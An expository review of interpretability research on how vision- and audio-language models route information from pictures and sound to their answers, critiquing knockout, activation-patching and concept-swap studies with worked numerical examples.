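*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) used knockouts to study how information from sound reaches the answer in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Stopping the question from attending to audio and video caused large drops in the middle layers, while stopping the last position from attending to them changed almost nothing. The paper concludes that the information reaches the answer through the question rather than directly. However, the second result shows only that the model can answer without the direct route, and it may still rely on that route when it is open.

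A large drop is also ambiguous because question states computed without any picture may be unlike anything the later layers handled in training. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) blocks the path from picture to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B to validate its account of how visual information turns into language. A model blocked this thoroughly may work differently from the intact model, so the result may not show how the intact model works.

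### Swapping states between two runs

Patching leaves every route open and changes what travels along it. The researcher needs two inputs with the same question and different answers, for instance a picture of a square and one of a circle, both with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?". The square is the original input $x$, and the circle is the counterfactual input $\tilde{x}$. The procedure has three steps:

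1. Run the model on the circle and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the square up to layer $\ell$, then replace the states at a chosen group of positions $G$ with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the answer moves from "square" to "circle".

In symbols, the state at position $k$ becomes

$$h'_\ell(x_k) = \begin{cases} h_\ell(\tilde{x}_k) & k \in G \\ h_\ell(x_k) & k \notin G \end{cases}$$

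The restoration score measures how far the answer moved. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the probability of the counterfactual answer, here "circle", in the ordinary run on the square, $p_{\text{cf}}$ its probability in the run on the circle, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ its probability after the swap. Then

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{cf}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "circle" a probability of 0.02 when it sees the square, 0.92 when it sees the circle, and 0.83 after patching. The score is $(0.83 - 0.02)/(0.92 - 0.02) = 0.81/0.90 = 0.90$, so the swapped states moved the probability 90% of the way from its value for the square to its value for the circle.

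Deeper layers give the useful evidence about the route. A high score for the image positions in an early layer is weak evidence, because every later position will receive information from the swapped picture. If the picture's content moves into the question positions, then at some depth swapping the image states stops changing the answer and swapping the question states starts to change it. If the last position attends directly to the image positions, swapping the question states has no effect at any depth, and swapping the image states changes the answer until the last position has received their content.

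The sweep has to cover all layers because the depth of this transfer seems to vary. Zhang and colleagues place it in the first quarter of LLaVA-1.5-13B's layers. *Process-then-Retrieve*, a study of PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL, instead finds significant visual attention only in the final layers.

### Two routes in one model

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to three tasks: naming an object (recognition), identifying where one object is relative to another (spatial relations), and identifying where a single object is in the picture (localisation). Most of the results come from Qwen3-VL-4B, with repeats on InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and two larger Qwen3-VL models.

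Each task had 400 drawings of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. The two drawings in a pair differed in only one respect, such as the shape or its position. The researchers also used photographs. For recognition, they took Neo and colleagues' questions (mostly "What is the person holding?") and paired photographs of different objects. For the other tasks, they mirrored each photograph, which turns "left" into "right". They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images.

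They patched three groups separately: the image positions, the written question, and the last position. In one experiment, they swapped the question states in every layer at once. The last position then had access to a square in the image states and whatever the question states had picked up from the circle. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer followed the question states:

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Followed the question states |
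|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 200 | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Shapes | 200 | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Shapes | 200 | 0.0% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. In recognition, swapping the question states had no effect at any layer. In spatial relations, influence passed from the image positions to the question positions in the middle layers, and from there to the last position. Salazar and colleagues call the first pathway direct and the second text-mediated.

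For localisation, the model used the direct route with drawings of shapes and the text-mediated route with photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains distractors, so the model must pick out the object in question before it can locate it. This is plausible, but the photographs also differ from the drawings in style, and the photograph pairs tested only left and right. Adding distractor shapes to the drawings one at a time would test the explanation directly.

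The results above come from prompts that asked for a single word. When the prompt listed the possible answers instead, swapping the question states changed the model's answers in recognition too, although accuracy stayed about the same. Rephrasing the question without listing the answers did not change the routes. The route might change because a list of answers gives the model positions at "circle" and "square" where it can compare each word with the picture.

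The routes were similar in the larger Qwen models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, answers followed the question states in 100% of relation pairs with shapes and 0% of recognition pairs. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern with somewhat lower restoration scores. LLaVA did too, except that it also used the text-mediated route to locate shapes.

### A fallback route through the question

The question states in the recognition task had no influence in these swaps, but they weren't empty. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question states from a run on the real picture, in every layer. The model could now learn about the picture only from the question positions. They also ran knockouts on undisturbed pictures. The last two columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

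| Task | Pictures | Accuracy with noise and inserted question states | Picture to last position blocked | Picture to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Spatial relations | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
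| Localisation | Photographs | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For recognition, patching indicates that the direct route decides the answer when it is open. Knockouts alone would not show this, because the model can still name the object from what the question positions hold when the direct route is blocked. Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. They recommend paired patching to find the route in use, knockouts to test whether that route is necessary, and patching into a noise picture to test whether the alternative route is sufficient.

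The fallback also works in the other direction. Relations between shapes normally go through the question, yet blocking the path from picture to question lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points, to 89.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Blocking the path from the question to the last position did not lower accuracy at all. Salazar and colleagues leave open why. The information may have travelled through the template positions around the question, which they neither blocked nor patched, or the model may have switched to the direct route.

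The recognition results would look much the same whether the question route takes over only when the direct one closes, as "fallback" suggests, or both routes always contribute and the direct one outweighs the other. Suppose the image states add 8 to the log-odds of "square" over "circle" and the question states add 3, for a total of 11. Swapping the question states changes the 3 to −3 and lowers the total to 5, so "circle" has a probability of 0.7% and the restoration score is below 0.01. If noise removes the contribution of the image states, the remaining 3 still gives "square" a probability of 95%. In this example, the restoration score is close to zero even though the question states supply more than a quarter of the evidence in every ordinary run.

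Measuring restoration in log-odds would distinguish the two possibilities. In this example, the swap moves the log-odds by 6 out of a possible 22, or 27%, whereas a true fallback would leave them unchanged.

The accuracies also need caution because, for the single-word prompts, Salazar and colleagues scored whichever permitted answer had the highest probability, even if a different word was more probable. On the localisation task with shapes, Qwen3-VL-4B's most probable word was "center" for 184 of the 400 drawings, although no shape was in the centre. Its accuracy was still 100% because the right direction always ranked above the other three. After the researchers inserted the question states into the noise run, the most probable word was "center" in 399 cases. Accuracy remained 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. So the question states preserved the direction but weren't enough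 to make the model output it.

### How the earlier knockouts fit together

Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object is, and patching finds the direct route for that task. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types include both possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". Two others compare objects or check for several at once, and the last includes questions about where something is in a photograph. These six types resemble the conditions in which Salazar and colleagues found text mediation. Both knockout studies may therefore be right for the questions they used.

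Neo and colleagues found that blocking the direct route reduced LLaVA's performance by about a third, but Salazar and colleagues found no loss in Qwen3-VL-4B on the same kind of question. The newer model may have a better fallback, or the scoring may explain some of the difference, since Neo and colleagues scored the model's actual next word and Salazar and colleagues scored its choice among 22 object names.

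LLaVA also produced a result that the two routes don't explain. Blocking the path from picture to question lowered its recognition of shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without a picture. If the last position reads the shape directly from the picture, as the patching results for LLaVA suggest, blocking that path should not have stopped it. LLaVA may use the picture only if its question states indicate that there is one. Patching would miss this condition because both runs contain a picture. The swap changes which shape the question states hold, but they still hold one. Running the all-layer swap on LLaVA would test this explanation. If the model still named the shape in the image states, the question states would be necessary for an answer but would not determine which shape it names.

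### A route is not a format

"Text-mediated" means that information passes through the positions of the written question. The term can mislead readers who want to know whether a model works in words. Patching replaces the whole state at those positions, thousands of numbers at once, so the result is the same whether the state represents "left" as the word, as a coordinate, or as a pattern that no readout can decode.

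Finding that a model uses the direct route is just as uninformative about format. In recognition, the last position reads from image positions, but Neo and colleagues decoded some image states into object names. A model could turn a patch into the word "bicycle" at the patch's own position, and the last position could then read the word from there. This route would count as direct but still involve a text-like intermediate.

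Patching can show researchers where to test the format of the information a model uses. In Qwen3-VL-4B, swapping the states at the question positions doesn't change the model's answer about a lone shape, so decoding those states can't reveal how it ordinarily recognises the shape. For spatial relations, the middle-layer question states are the right place to look. Finding out what form the information takes there requires a narrower intervention that swaps a single concept and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

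### Tracing sound into the question

Patching is harder with speech because two recordings rarely line up. "Japan" takes longer to say than "France", so the states at a given audio position may belong to different words in the two recordings. Swapping states at matching positions in the written prompt avoids this problem, provided that prompt is the same in both runs.

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, avoided the problem differently, by replacing the recording with silence of the same length. They then inserted text states from the run with the real recording into the silent run and measured how much of the right answer's probability was recovered, using the same formula as the restoration score. They tested Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral and two DeSTA models on questions about an animal's identity or a speaker's emotion,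 gender or language.

Inserting the states at all text positions in a single layer gave different curves for the three model families. In the DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero until the final third of the network, around layers 18 to 31, where it rose sharply. In Voxtral, it peaked earlier than in the other two families, at least for emotion and gender. So in Qwen2-Audio, the states at the text positions before layer 18 probably contain little information about these attributes that could restore the answer.

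Chen and colleagues then inserted states at one position at a time. The last position had the largest effect in every model, which they interpret as an information bottleneck. Part of this result is unavoidable because the model computes its answer from the last position's final state, so inserting that state recovers the answer completely, whatever route the information took. The smaller effects at other positions are more informative. In the middle layers, the positions of the listed answers also had an effect for some attributes, such as animals in the Qwen models and language in DeSTA and Voxtral.

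Every prompt in the study listed the possible answers, as in "Possible options: male, female". In Salazar and colleagues' recognition task, such a list was enough to make the model use the question positions, so the activity at the answer words may depend on the prompt. Repeating the test without the list would show whether it does.

Silence, like the noise picture, gives the text states no competing input. The results therefore show where the text positions hold enough information to restore an answer, but not which route determines the answer when a real recording is present. Competition between inputs can be strong. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that blocking visual pathways in the deep layers of MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 improved their understanding of the sound.

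None of the four attributes is something a speaker says. A dog's bark has no transcript, for example, and a speaker's gender isn't stated in the words. To trace spoken words, one could pair a recording that asks for the capital of France with one that asks for the capital of Japan, keep the written instruction the same, and swap the model's states at the instruction tokens between the two runs. If the answer changed from "Paris" to "Tokyo", information about the country would have passed through those tokens.

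### Tone that barely reaches the answer

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on three collections of recordings in which people say the same words in different tones of voice. Speakers said "He is on the lilo" as a statement or as a question, and actors read the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices.

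They first checked whether the logit lens could tell the categories apart at the last position of the prompt. Then they compared the model's answers in three conditions: with the transcript alone, with the audio, and with a transcript that also states the tone in words. The share of the available improvement that the audio achieves is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with stated tone} - \text{transcript}}$$

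where each term is the model's recall, the share of cases in a category that it identifies. After excluding one combination because of overlap with training data, they had eleven combinations of model and collection. In seven, the lens could read the tone but the answers reflected only part of it. On questions and statements, for instance, Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 36% of the available range. Audio Flamingo 3 was the main exception, with 92% on one collection of acted emotions.

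To find out whether the readable signal can affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged changed the state at the last position, in the layer where the lens separated the categories best. One method, direction injection, adds a multiple of the difference between the two categories' average states:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the state by the average distance between, for example, neutral and angry recordings. In all 18 combinations of model and contrast, a larger $\alpha$ raised the log-odds of the intended answer, with slopes from 0.29 to 3.20.

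The researchers chose a layer where the lens already gave angry recordings relatively higher scores for "angry". Adding the average difference at that layer should therefore push the output towards "angry" unless the later layers cancel it. The positive slopes show that the later layers don't cancel it, but they don't establish that the model ordinarily bases its answer on this signal.

Patching gives a more natural test because the inserted state comes from a real recording. On VESUS, the collection Peng and Nuchged used for their main patching results, all 16 swaps shifted the log-odds in the expected direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni, replacing a neutral recording's state with an angry one's raised the log-odds of "angry" by 1.3, and the reverse swap lowered them by the same amount. The shifts ranged from 3.3 to 5.2 in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5, and were at most 0.6 in Phi-4.

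If the remaining layers use little additional information from the recording, a patched run will nearly reproduce the output for the recording that supplied the state. The shift of 1.3 is then roughly the difference that tone already makes in Qwen's ordinary runs. For example, the log-odds of "angry" might be −1.8 for a neutral voice (a probability of 14%) and −0.5 for an angry one (38%). The model would answer "neutral" both times, even though tone had clearly influenced it. The researchers' term "underused" would describe this better than "ignored", which is too strong.

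The intervention could also change the model's answers. On acted neutral and angry recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's recall for anger rose from 0.366 without the intervention to 1.000 at $\alpha = 2$. A model that always answered "angry" would have the same recall, and Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong injections also changed the answers for some recordings from the other category. They describe the effect as a push towards one answer rather than a selective correction of errors.

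They also traced the signal to between 33 and 102 features of a sparse autoencoder. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, the most influential features for emotion correlated with the recording's loudness (0.51 to 0.73 on acted speech). The state that produces the answer might therefore still contain acoustic information alongside the word "angry", although a feature that represented only the word would show a similar correlation, because angry speech is usually louder.

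DeSTA2.5 comes closest to representing information without using it. A linear probe on its last-position states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the slope for this contrast was 0.29, the smallest of the 18. The model answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt described the tone in words.

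## Inserting words and testing whether decoded text is enough

Patching replaces thousands of numbers in a hidden state at once, so it can show that the state determines the answer, but not which part of the state does. A concept swap makes a much smaller change. The researcher removes the component that stands for one word, adds the component for another, and runs the remaining layers. If the spoken question is "What is the capital of France?" and the swap replaces "France" with "Japan", a model that uses that component should answer "Tokyo".

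### Why a new capital is better evidence than a new country

Let $d_{\text{old}}$ be a direction for "France" and $d_{\text{new}}$ a direction for "Japan", each scaled to length one. The swap changes the state $h$ to

$$h' = h - (d_{\text{old}}^\top h)\,d_{\text{old}} + \beta\,d_{\text{new}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of "Japan" to add.

If the instruction tells the model to repeat the country's name and it outputs "Japan" after the swap, that is weak evidence that the model uses the inserted word in its computation. Each layer adds to the state, so a vector inserted at layer 15 is still there at the output unless a later layer cancels it. If the direction came from the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, the researcher chose it because it raises the score of "Japan". The edit could therefore produce "Japan" without any later layer using it.

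"Tokyo" is better evidence because nobody inserted it, so the later layers probably had to compute the capital from the country. Some of the effect could still be direct, since related words tend to have similar output vectors. If the vectors for "Japan" and "Tokyo" have the same length and a cosine of 0.3, an edit that directly raises the score of "Japan" by 10 also raises the score of "Tokyo" by 3.

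Asking several questions after the same edit helps rule this out. Swapping France for Germany should change the capital to Berlin but leave the currency as the euro and the continent as Europe. An edit that only favoured words associated with Germany might produce "mark", the old currency.

The new inference also has to appear before the model writes the new word. In a text-only test, Wu and colleagues gave Llama models unfinished sums such as "4=1+" and pushed the state at the plus sign from "three" towards "two". At the best strength, the models wrote "2" and then "+1" in more than 90% of 846 sums, which keeps the equation true. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the edit changed the models' reasoning. But the text already reads "4=1+2" before the model writes "+1", so an unedited model would probably complete it the same way.

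Even a clean change from Paris to Tokyo doesn't show whether the edited component carries the word "Japan" or the idea of Japan. A further test could replace "the Netherlands" with "Holland", then ask for the capital and for the first letter of the name the speaker used. The capital should stay the same, and the letter should change from N to H only if the component carries the word itself.

### Adding without deleting, and deleting without adding

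A swap combines a deletion with an addition, and these can have very different effects. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested them separately in five text models. (These are not the same Huang and Wang who adapted the Jacobian lens to pictures.) The tests used 1,200 pairs of unfinished sentences, each leading to an answer through a concept it never names. For example, a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light requires the concept "black hole" to reach the answer "event horizon".

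"Black hole" spans two tokens, as do many country names, so no single row of the output matrix represents it. To get a direction for such a concept, the researchers had the model process it in a fixed prompt that ends with an unrelated sentence about Paris. They took the model's states over that last sentence, subtracted a background average for each position, and averaged the results.

For each sentence, they removed its own concept, added the concept from the partner sentence, and checked which answers ranked among the ten most probable tokens. The table shows the results for two of the models, as percentages of 2,400 trials. A clean swap means the partner's answer was in the top ten and the original answer was not.

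| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B: partner's answer | Original answer | Clean swap | Llama-3.3-70B: partner's answer | Original answer | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and add | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 | 59.0 |
| Add only | 39.6 | 38.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 | 8.3 | 54.9 |
| Delete only | 4.0 | 33.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 41.7 | 1.5 |
| Add a random direction | 3.6 | 89.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 92.7 | 0.8 |

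The addition introduces the new answer. In the larger model it also removes most of the old answers, and deletion contributes little. In the smaller model, deletion raises the share of clean swaps from 22.2% to 38.2%. Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest of the five models, reached 15.7% with both operations.

The delete-only row is the closest to an erasure test. Removing the concept pushed the original answer out of the top ten in about two thirds of trials in Llama-3.1-8B, suggesting the model needed it. But the random directions match only the addition in size, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm an equally large but irrelevant deletion would do. The measure is also generous, because an answer can rank tenth without the model giving it.

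Still, these swaps change an inference rather than a name, and the random additions rarely do, so a swap can work when the input is text. The question for speech and pictures is whether a direction derived from words has the same effect on the states they produce.

### English words in pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Chameleon, a model that takes in pictures and text. They showed it pictures containing two colours, chosen from red, green, blue and black. At the positions of one colour, they replaced the hidden states with the output vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They did this in every layer from a chosen layer onwards, then asked the model which two colours it saw.

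An answer counted as correct only if it included both the new colour and the unchanged colour. This guards against the inserted word simply making the model more likely to say "green", which should also affect its answer about the other colour. With the best starting layer, the model passed in more than 80% of 48 cases.

The result shows that Chameleon can treat a vector built from English words as the colour of a region. It is weaker evidence that the original image states worked like words, because the edit overwrote them completely. The test also covers only naming the colour. Wu and colleagues tried questions that need a further step, such as which country's flag has these two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even without an edit.

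In their audio experiment, they played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN, an audio-language model, and asked "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output vector for another animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal's name. Swapping a mammal's name for a non-mammal's made "yes" less probable, and the reverse swap made it more probable, so the edit was not simply favouring one answer.

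"Yes" and "no" are not animal names, so this result is better evidence than the colour result. But "dog" and "duck" may differ along a direction that already separates mammals from birds, and later layers could respond to that direction without identifying either animal. Swapping a dog for a horse would be a useful control, since the answer should stay "yes". More specific questions, such as what the animal's young are called, would have a different answer for each animal.

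In July 2026, a forum user posted an exploratory experiment with Jacobian-lens directions in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For all 39 photographs without a lamp, the model answered that there was one, although the lens ranked "lamp" much lower at the image positions than the objects that were present. When asked to choose between a lamp and an object in the photograph, the model chose correctly in 77 of 78 trials. The user also swapped the strengths of the "dog" and "cat" directions for a photograph of a Dalmatian, and the model described a cat with black and white spots. A full swap typically produced only a tie between the two animals, and changing the answer took an edit about 1.25 to 1.5 times as strong. The experiment covers one model and 13 kinds of object, and its edits mostly change what the model names.

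### Swapping several directions at once

Huang and Wang ran the most thorough swaps in vision-language models. They started with Gurnee and colleagues' method, which measures how strongly a state points along the Jacobian-lens directions for two words, then exchanges the two values. If "Canada" has a value of 6 and "Australia" a value of 1, the swap gives "Canada" 1 and "Australia" 6.

When Qwen3-VL-8B was shown a picture of the Canadian flag and asked to name the country, this swap changed its answer to "Australia". The model still answered "Ottawa" when asked for the country's capital. Someone who had asked only for the country's name would have concluded that the swap had replaced Canada with Australia.

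Huang and Wang suspected that one word direction captures too little of what the model represents about a country. They therefore replaced the part of the state that lies along a whole set of directions. If $P$ projects onto that set, $h^{s}$ is the state from the run on the Canadian flag, and $h^{t}$ is the state from a run on the Australian flag, the edited state is

$$h' = (I - P)\,h^{s} + P\,h^{t}$$

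One kind of set collects forms of the country's name, such as "Canada", "canada", "Canadian", the Chinese word for Canada, and fragments such as "can". The other is built by choosing tokens one at a time from the whole vocabulary, each time adding the direction that best helps rebuild the difference between this flag's state and the average state for other countries. With 25 such directions per country, the answer about the capital changed to "Canberra".

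They repeated the test with pairs drawn from 50 flags, editing every layer of the backbone. Replacing only the component along the name changed nearly every answer about the country. For questions about capitals, even the broadest set of name forms, with about eight directions per country, changed fewer than half of the answers, while five directions per country from the other method changed nearly all of them.

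The model may look up capitals from something broader than the country's name. The directions that worked best support this. For Canada, the five with the largest weights in the set of 25 were "Canada", "Canadian", "maple", ".c" and "bc". "bc" ranked 7,376th when Huang and Wang decoded the state, so reading off the top words would miss it. The model may hold a general representation of Canada that overlaps with the word, as a semantic hub would.

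But the sets also differ in how much they change the state. The second method chooses directions that rebuild the difference between states, so replacing them generally moves the state further. A fair comparison would make the edits the same size before attributing the result to what the directions mean.

The copied component may also contain some of the answer. It comes from a run in which the model received the same question about the Australian flag, so its late-layer states already point towards "Canberra". Huang and Wang excluded the capitals' tokens when they chose directions for this test, but the directions for "Australia" and "Canberra" probably overlap, so copying one would copy part of the other. Edits that stop before the capital becomes readable are the most informative.

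The same edit also changed answers about other facts. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the capital from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND. Four of the six answers changed as intended, but the internet domain and the calling code did not. A direct push towards "Tunis" can't explain the new currency code, so the combined changes are stronger evidence than the capital alone.

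Questions that require another step are harder to interpret. When Huang and Wang replaced Canada with Greece and asked which region contains the capital, the answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The model wrote "Athens" first, so it could have worked out the region from its own output, just as the Llama models could have done with "+1".

### When a component can redirect an answer but isn't necessary

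Huang and Wang also tested whether the model needs the country component by replacing it with the one from a run on a plain grey picture, while keeping the question about the capital. To test whether the component was sufficient, they inserted the flag's component into the grey run. With 35 directions, the insertion recovered about 85% of the capitals. But the component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases.

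The model usually still answered "Ottawa" without the Canadian component, even though an Australian component could make it answer "Canberra". These results are compatible if the rest of the state also favours "Ottawa". Suppose the Canadian component adds 3 to the log-odds of "Ottawa" over "Canberra" and the rest of the state adds 2. Replacing that component with a neutral one reduces the total from 5 to 2, and the model still gives "Ottawa" a probability of 88%. Replacing it with an Australian component that contributes −3 reduces the total to −1, so the model favours "Canberra".

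In this example, the model uses the component in every ordinary run, and the necessity test misses it because other evidence is enough. The same results could arise if the component normally contributes nothing and the edit creates an effect of its own. The swap alone can't distinguish these cases.

In nine models from three families, larger models depended less often on the country component. They may store the same information in more places. If so, tests that remove one component will become less informative as models grow.

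### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can push the model into a state that no real input would produce. Wu and colleagues inserted the same colour vector at every edited position and kept it fixed through the later layers, whereas ordinary states differ between positions and change from layer to layer. Huang and Wang copied components from real runs, which is safer, but a state that mixes Canadian and Australian components may still be unlike anything in training. When they replaced Denmark with Jamaica and asked for the airport code of the capital, the answer changed from CPH to SIN, which is Singapore's code and suggests that the edit did more than swap the two countries.

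Researchers can also increase the strength of the added vector until the output changes. In the audio experiment with SALMONN, the effect grew with the size of the vector, and a large enough vector will change almost any model's output. Testing many layers and reporting the best one causes a similar problem. Researchers can avoid both problems by setting the strength from ordinary states and choosing the layer on separate examples. Gong and colleagues set the strength this way, measuring it on the partner sentence before looking at any edited answers.

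Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that changing a state along one direction can alter the answer even if the model never uses that direction to represent the concept. Suppose a state has two relevant coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Japan, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary run, but would make the model answer "Tokyo" if it fell to −1. The model normally finds the capital in some other way.

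Now take the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The France state is $(1,0)$ and the Japan state is $(-1,0)$, so their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing the first with the second gives

$$(1,0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,-1)$$

The answer changes to "Tokyo" because the edit uses a difference between the inputs in the first coordinate to activate the second, which is normally dormant. The direction therefore only appears to carry the country.

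Jacobian-lens directions could be vulnerable to this because they point where the output is most sensitive on average, whether or not ordinary inputs vary in those directions. Replacing the whole state is a partial check. In the example, it would give $(-1,0)$, which leaves the dormant coordinate at zero. If the narrow edit changes the answer and the full replacement doesn't, the narrow edit is misleading. Huang and Wang's tests didn't show this pattern, since full replacement produced the intended answer every time. But a full replacement also changes the activity along the route the model actually uses, so its success doesn't prove that the narrow edit worked through the same route.

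Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the semantic hub study) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They showed that explanations most people would accept can also meet it, and they attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every swap, but researchers still need to check whether the edited coordinates vary in ordinary runs and whether later layers respond to the part that varies.

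### Giving the decoded text to a second model

Billa tested more directly whether internal text is enough, without editing any states. He decoded Ultravox's audio positions at layer 31 with the logit lens and gave the text to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, Ultravox's backbone. That copy received the same prompt but no audio. Billa calls this setup an implicit cascade.

The table compares its answers with those of Ultravox. It also shows Ultravox's agreement with the ordinary pipeline, in which Whisper supplies the transcript.

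| Task | Accuracy, Ultravox | Accuracy, decoded text | Kappa, Whisper transcript | Kappa, decoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| SST-2 | 84.2% | 51.3% | 0.737 | 0.141 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.800 | 0.253 |
| MELD | 42.1% | 22.4% | 0.556 | 0.154 |

On AG News, the decoded text preserves the topic very well, even though only about a third of its tokens occur in the real transcript. Two systems with these accuracies and independent errors would reach a kappa of about 0.69 if they assigned the four topics equally often. Billa points out that a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify the topic.

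He also argues that if the second model behaves like Ultravox, the decoded text is causal for Ultravox's predictions. But such agreement shows only that the decoded text is informative, not that Ultravox uses it. In the Whisper column, Whisper's transcript predicts Ultravox's topic labels almost as well as the decoded text does, even though Ultravox never receives that transcript. Any text that preserves the topic will lead the same backbone to similar answers, including many of the same mistakes.

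On SST-2, the second model did little better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, while Ultravox was right 84.2% of the time. The decoded text was missing whatever Ultravox used to judge the reviews. Billa plausibly suggests that the decoding loses words such as "not". The logit lens keeps only the most probable token at each position, so the states could still contain "not" as the second most probable token, or in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. The low agreement is therefore evidence against this particular text, but not against internal text in general.

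The choice of layer is a more basic problem. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If Billa's layer 0 is the first of these, layer 31 is the last, and the audio positions can no longer affect the answer there. If layer 0 is instead the input vectors, layer 31 is the second-to-last layer, and the audio positions can still affect the answer through a single attention step.

He doesn't say which convention he uses, but the layers he lists go up in steps of four from 0 to 28 and then end at 31. If he had counted the input vectors as layer 0, the next step would have been 32, the last layer. Stopping at 31 suggests that his numbering had no layer 32, in which case no later layer would use the decoded states.

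Either way, the model has done most of the work of answering by then. At that depth, the lens also largely shows the model's prediction of the next words, such as "in July" after "House of Commons". A wrongly predicted date hardly affects the topic of a news report, but a wrong adjective can reverse the sentiment of a film review. This could explain the difference between AG News and SST-2 just as well as the loss of "not" could.

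Combining the implicit cascade with a concept swap would give a better test. The researcher would decode text from a middle layer, so that later layers can still use the audio positions, and choose recordings whose decoded text contains the decisive word. If Ultravox uses that word, replacing "France" with "Japan" in its hidden states should change its answer in the same way that replacing the written word changes the second model's answer. If only the second model's answer changes, the decoded word was sufficient for a text model, but the test would provide no evidence that Ultravox used it.

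### A model that has to pass speech through text embeddings

Instead of looking for text-like states in a finished model, one can build a model that has no other way to receive speech. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, did this with a connector called C-Gate, placed between Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each short stretch of sound, about 80 milliseconds long, C-Gate selects 16 tokens from the backbone's vocabulary and passes on a weighted average of their embeddings:

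$$e_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v}\,E_v$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected tokens, $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and the weights $\alpha_{t,v}$ are positive and sum to one. The embeddings stay fixed during training. The connector learns only which tokens to select and how to weight them, without a transcript that labels the correct tokens for a given moment.

The model transcribes well, with word error rates of 3.98% and 8.42% on the easier and harder test sets of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. It also identified the speaker's emotion in 84.3% of 2,063 test recordings, compared with 23.7% for always choosing the most common emotion. The emotion score may be somewhat inflated because the researchers split each collection by recording, so the same speaker could appear in both training and testing.

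They then changed the connector's output without retraining the model:

| Change | Emotion accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 4.0% |
| Equal weights for the 16 tokens | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Vectors shuffled in time | 52.3% | 187.5% |
| Only the top token kept | 55.9% | 337.1% |
| Recording replaced by silence | 17.2% | 97.7% |

The weights hardly matter, so the information is mainly in which tokens C-Gate selects and in what order. Transcription depends on the order far more than emotion recognition does, plausibly because a tone of voice often lasts through a whole sentence. Keeping only the top token ruins transcription, but the model had always received 16 in training. Testing whether a sequence of single tokens could be enough would require a model trained that way.

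Words for the emotions appeared in only 0.08% of the token selections, and the most common tokens were unrelated fragments that appeared in nearly every recording. Yet a simple classifier given only the counts of the 1,000 most common tokens identified the emotion 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same kind of classifier given Whisper's averaged states. This small advantage isn't surprising, since C-Gate's token selection was trained partly on emotion labels and Whisper was not.

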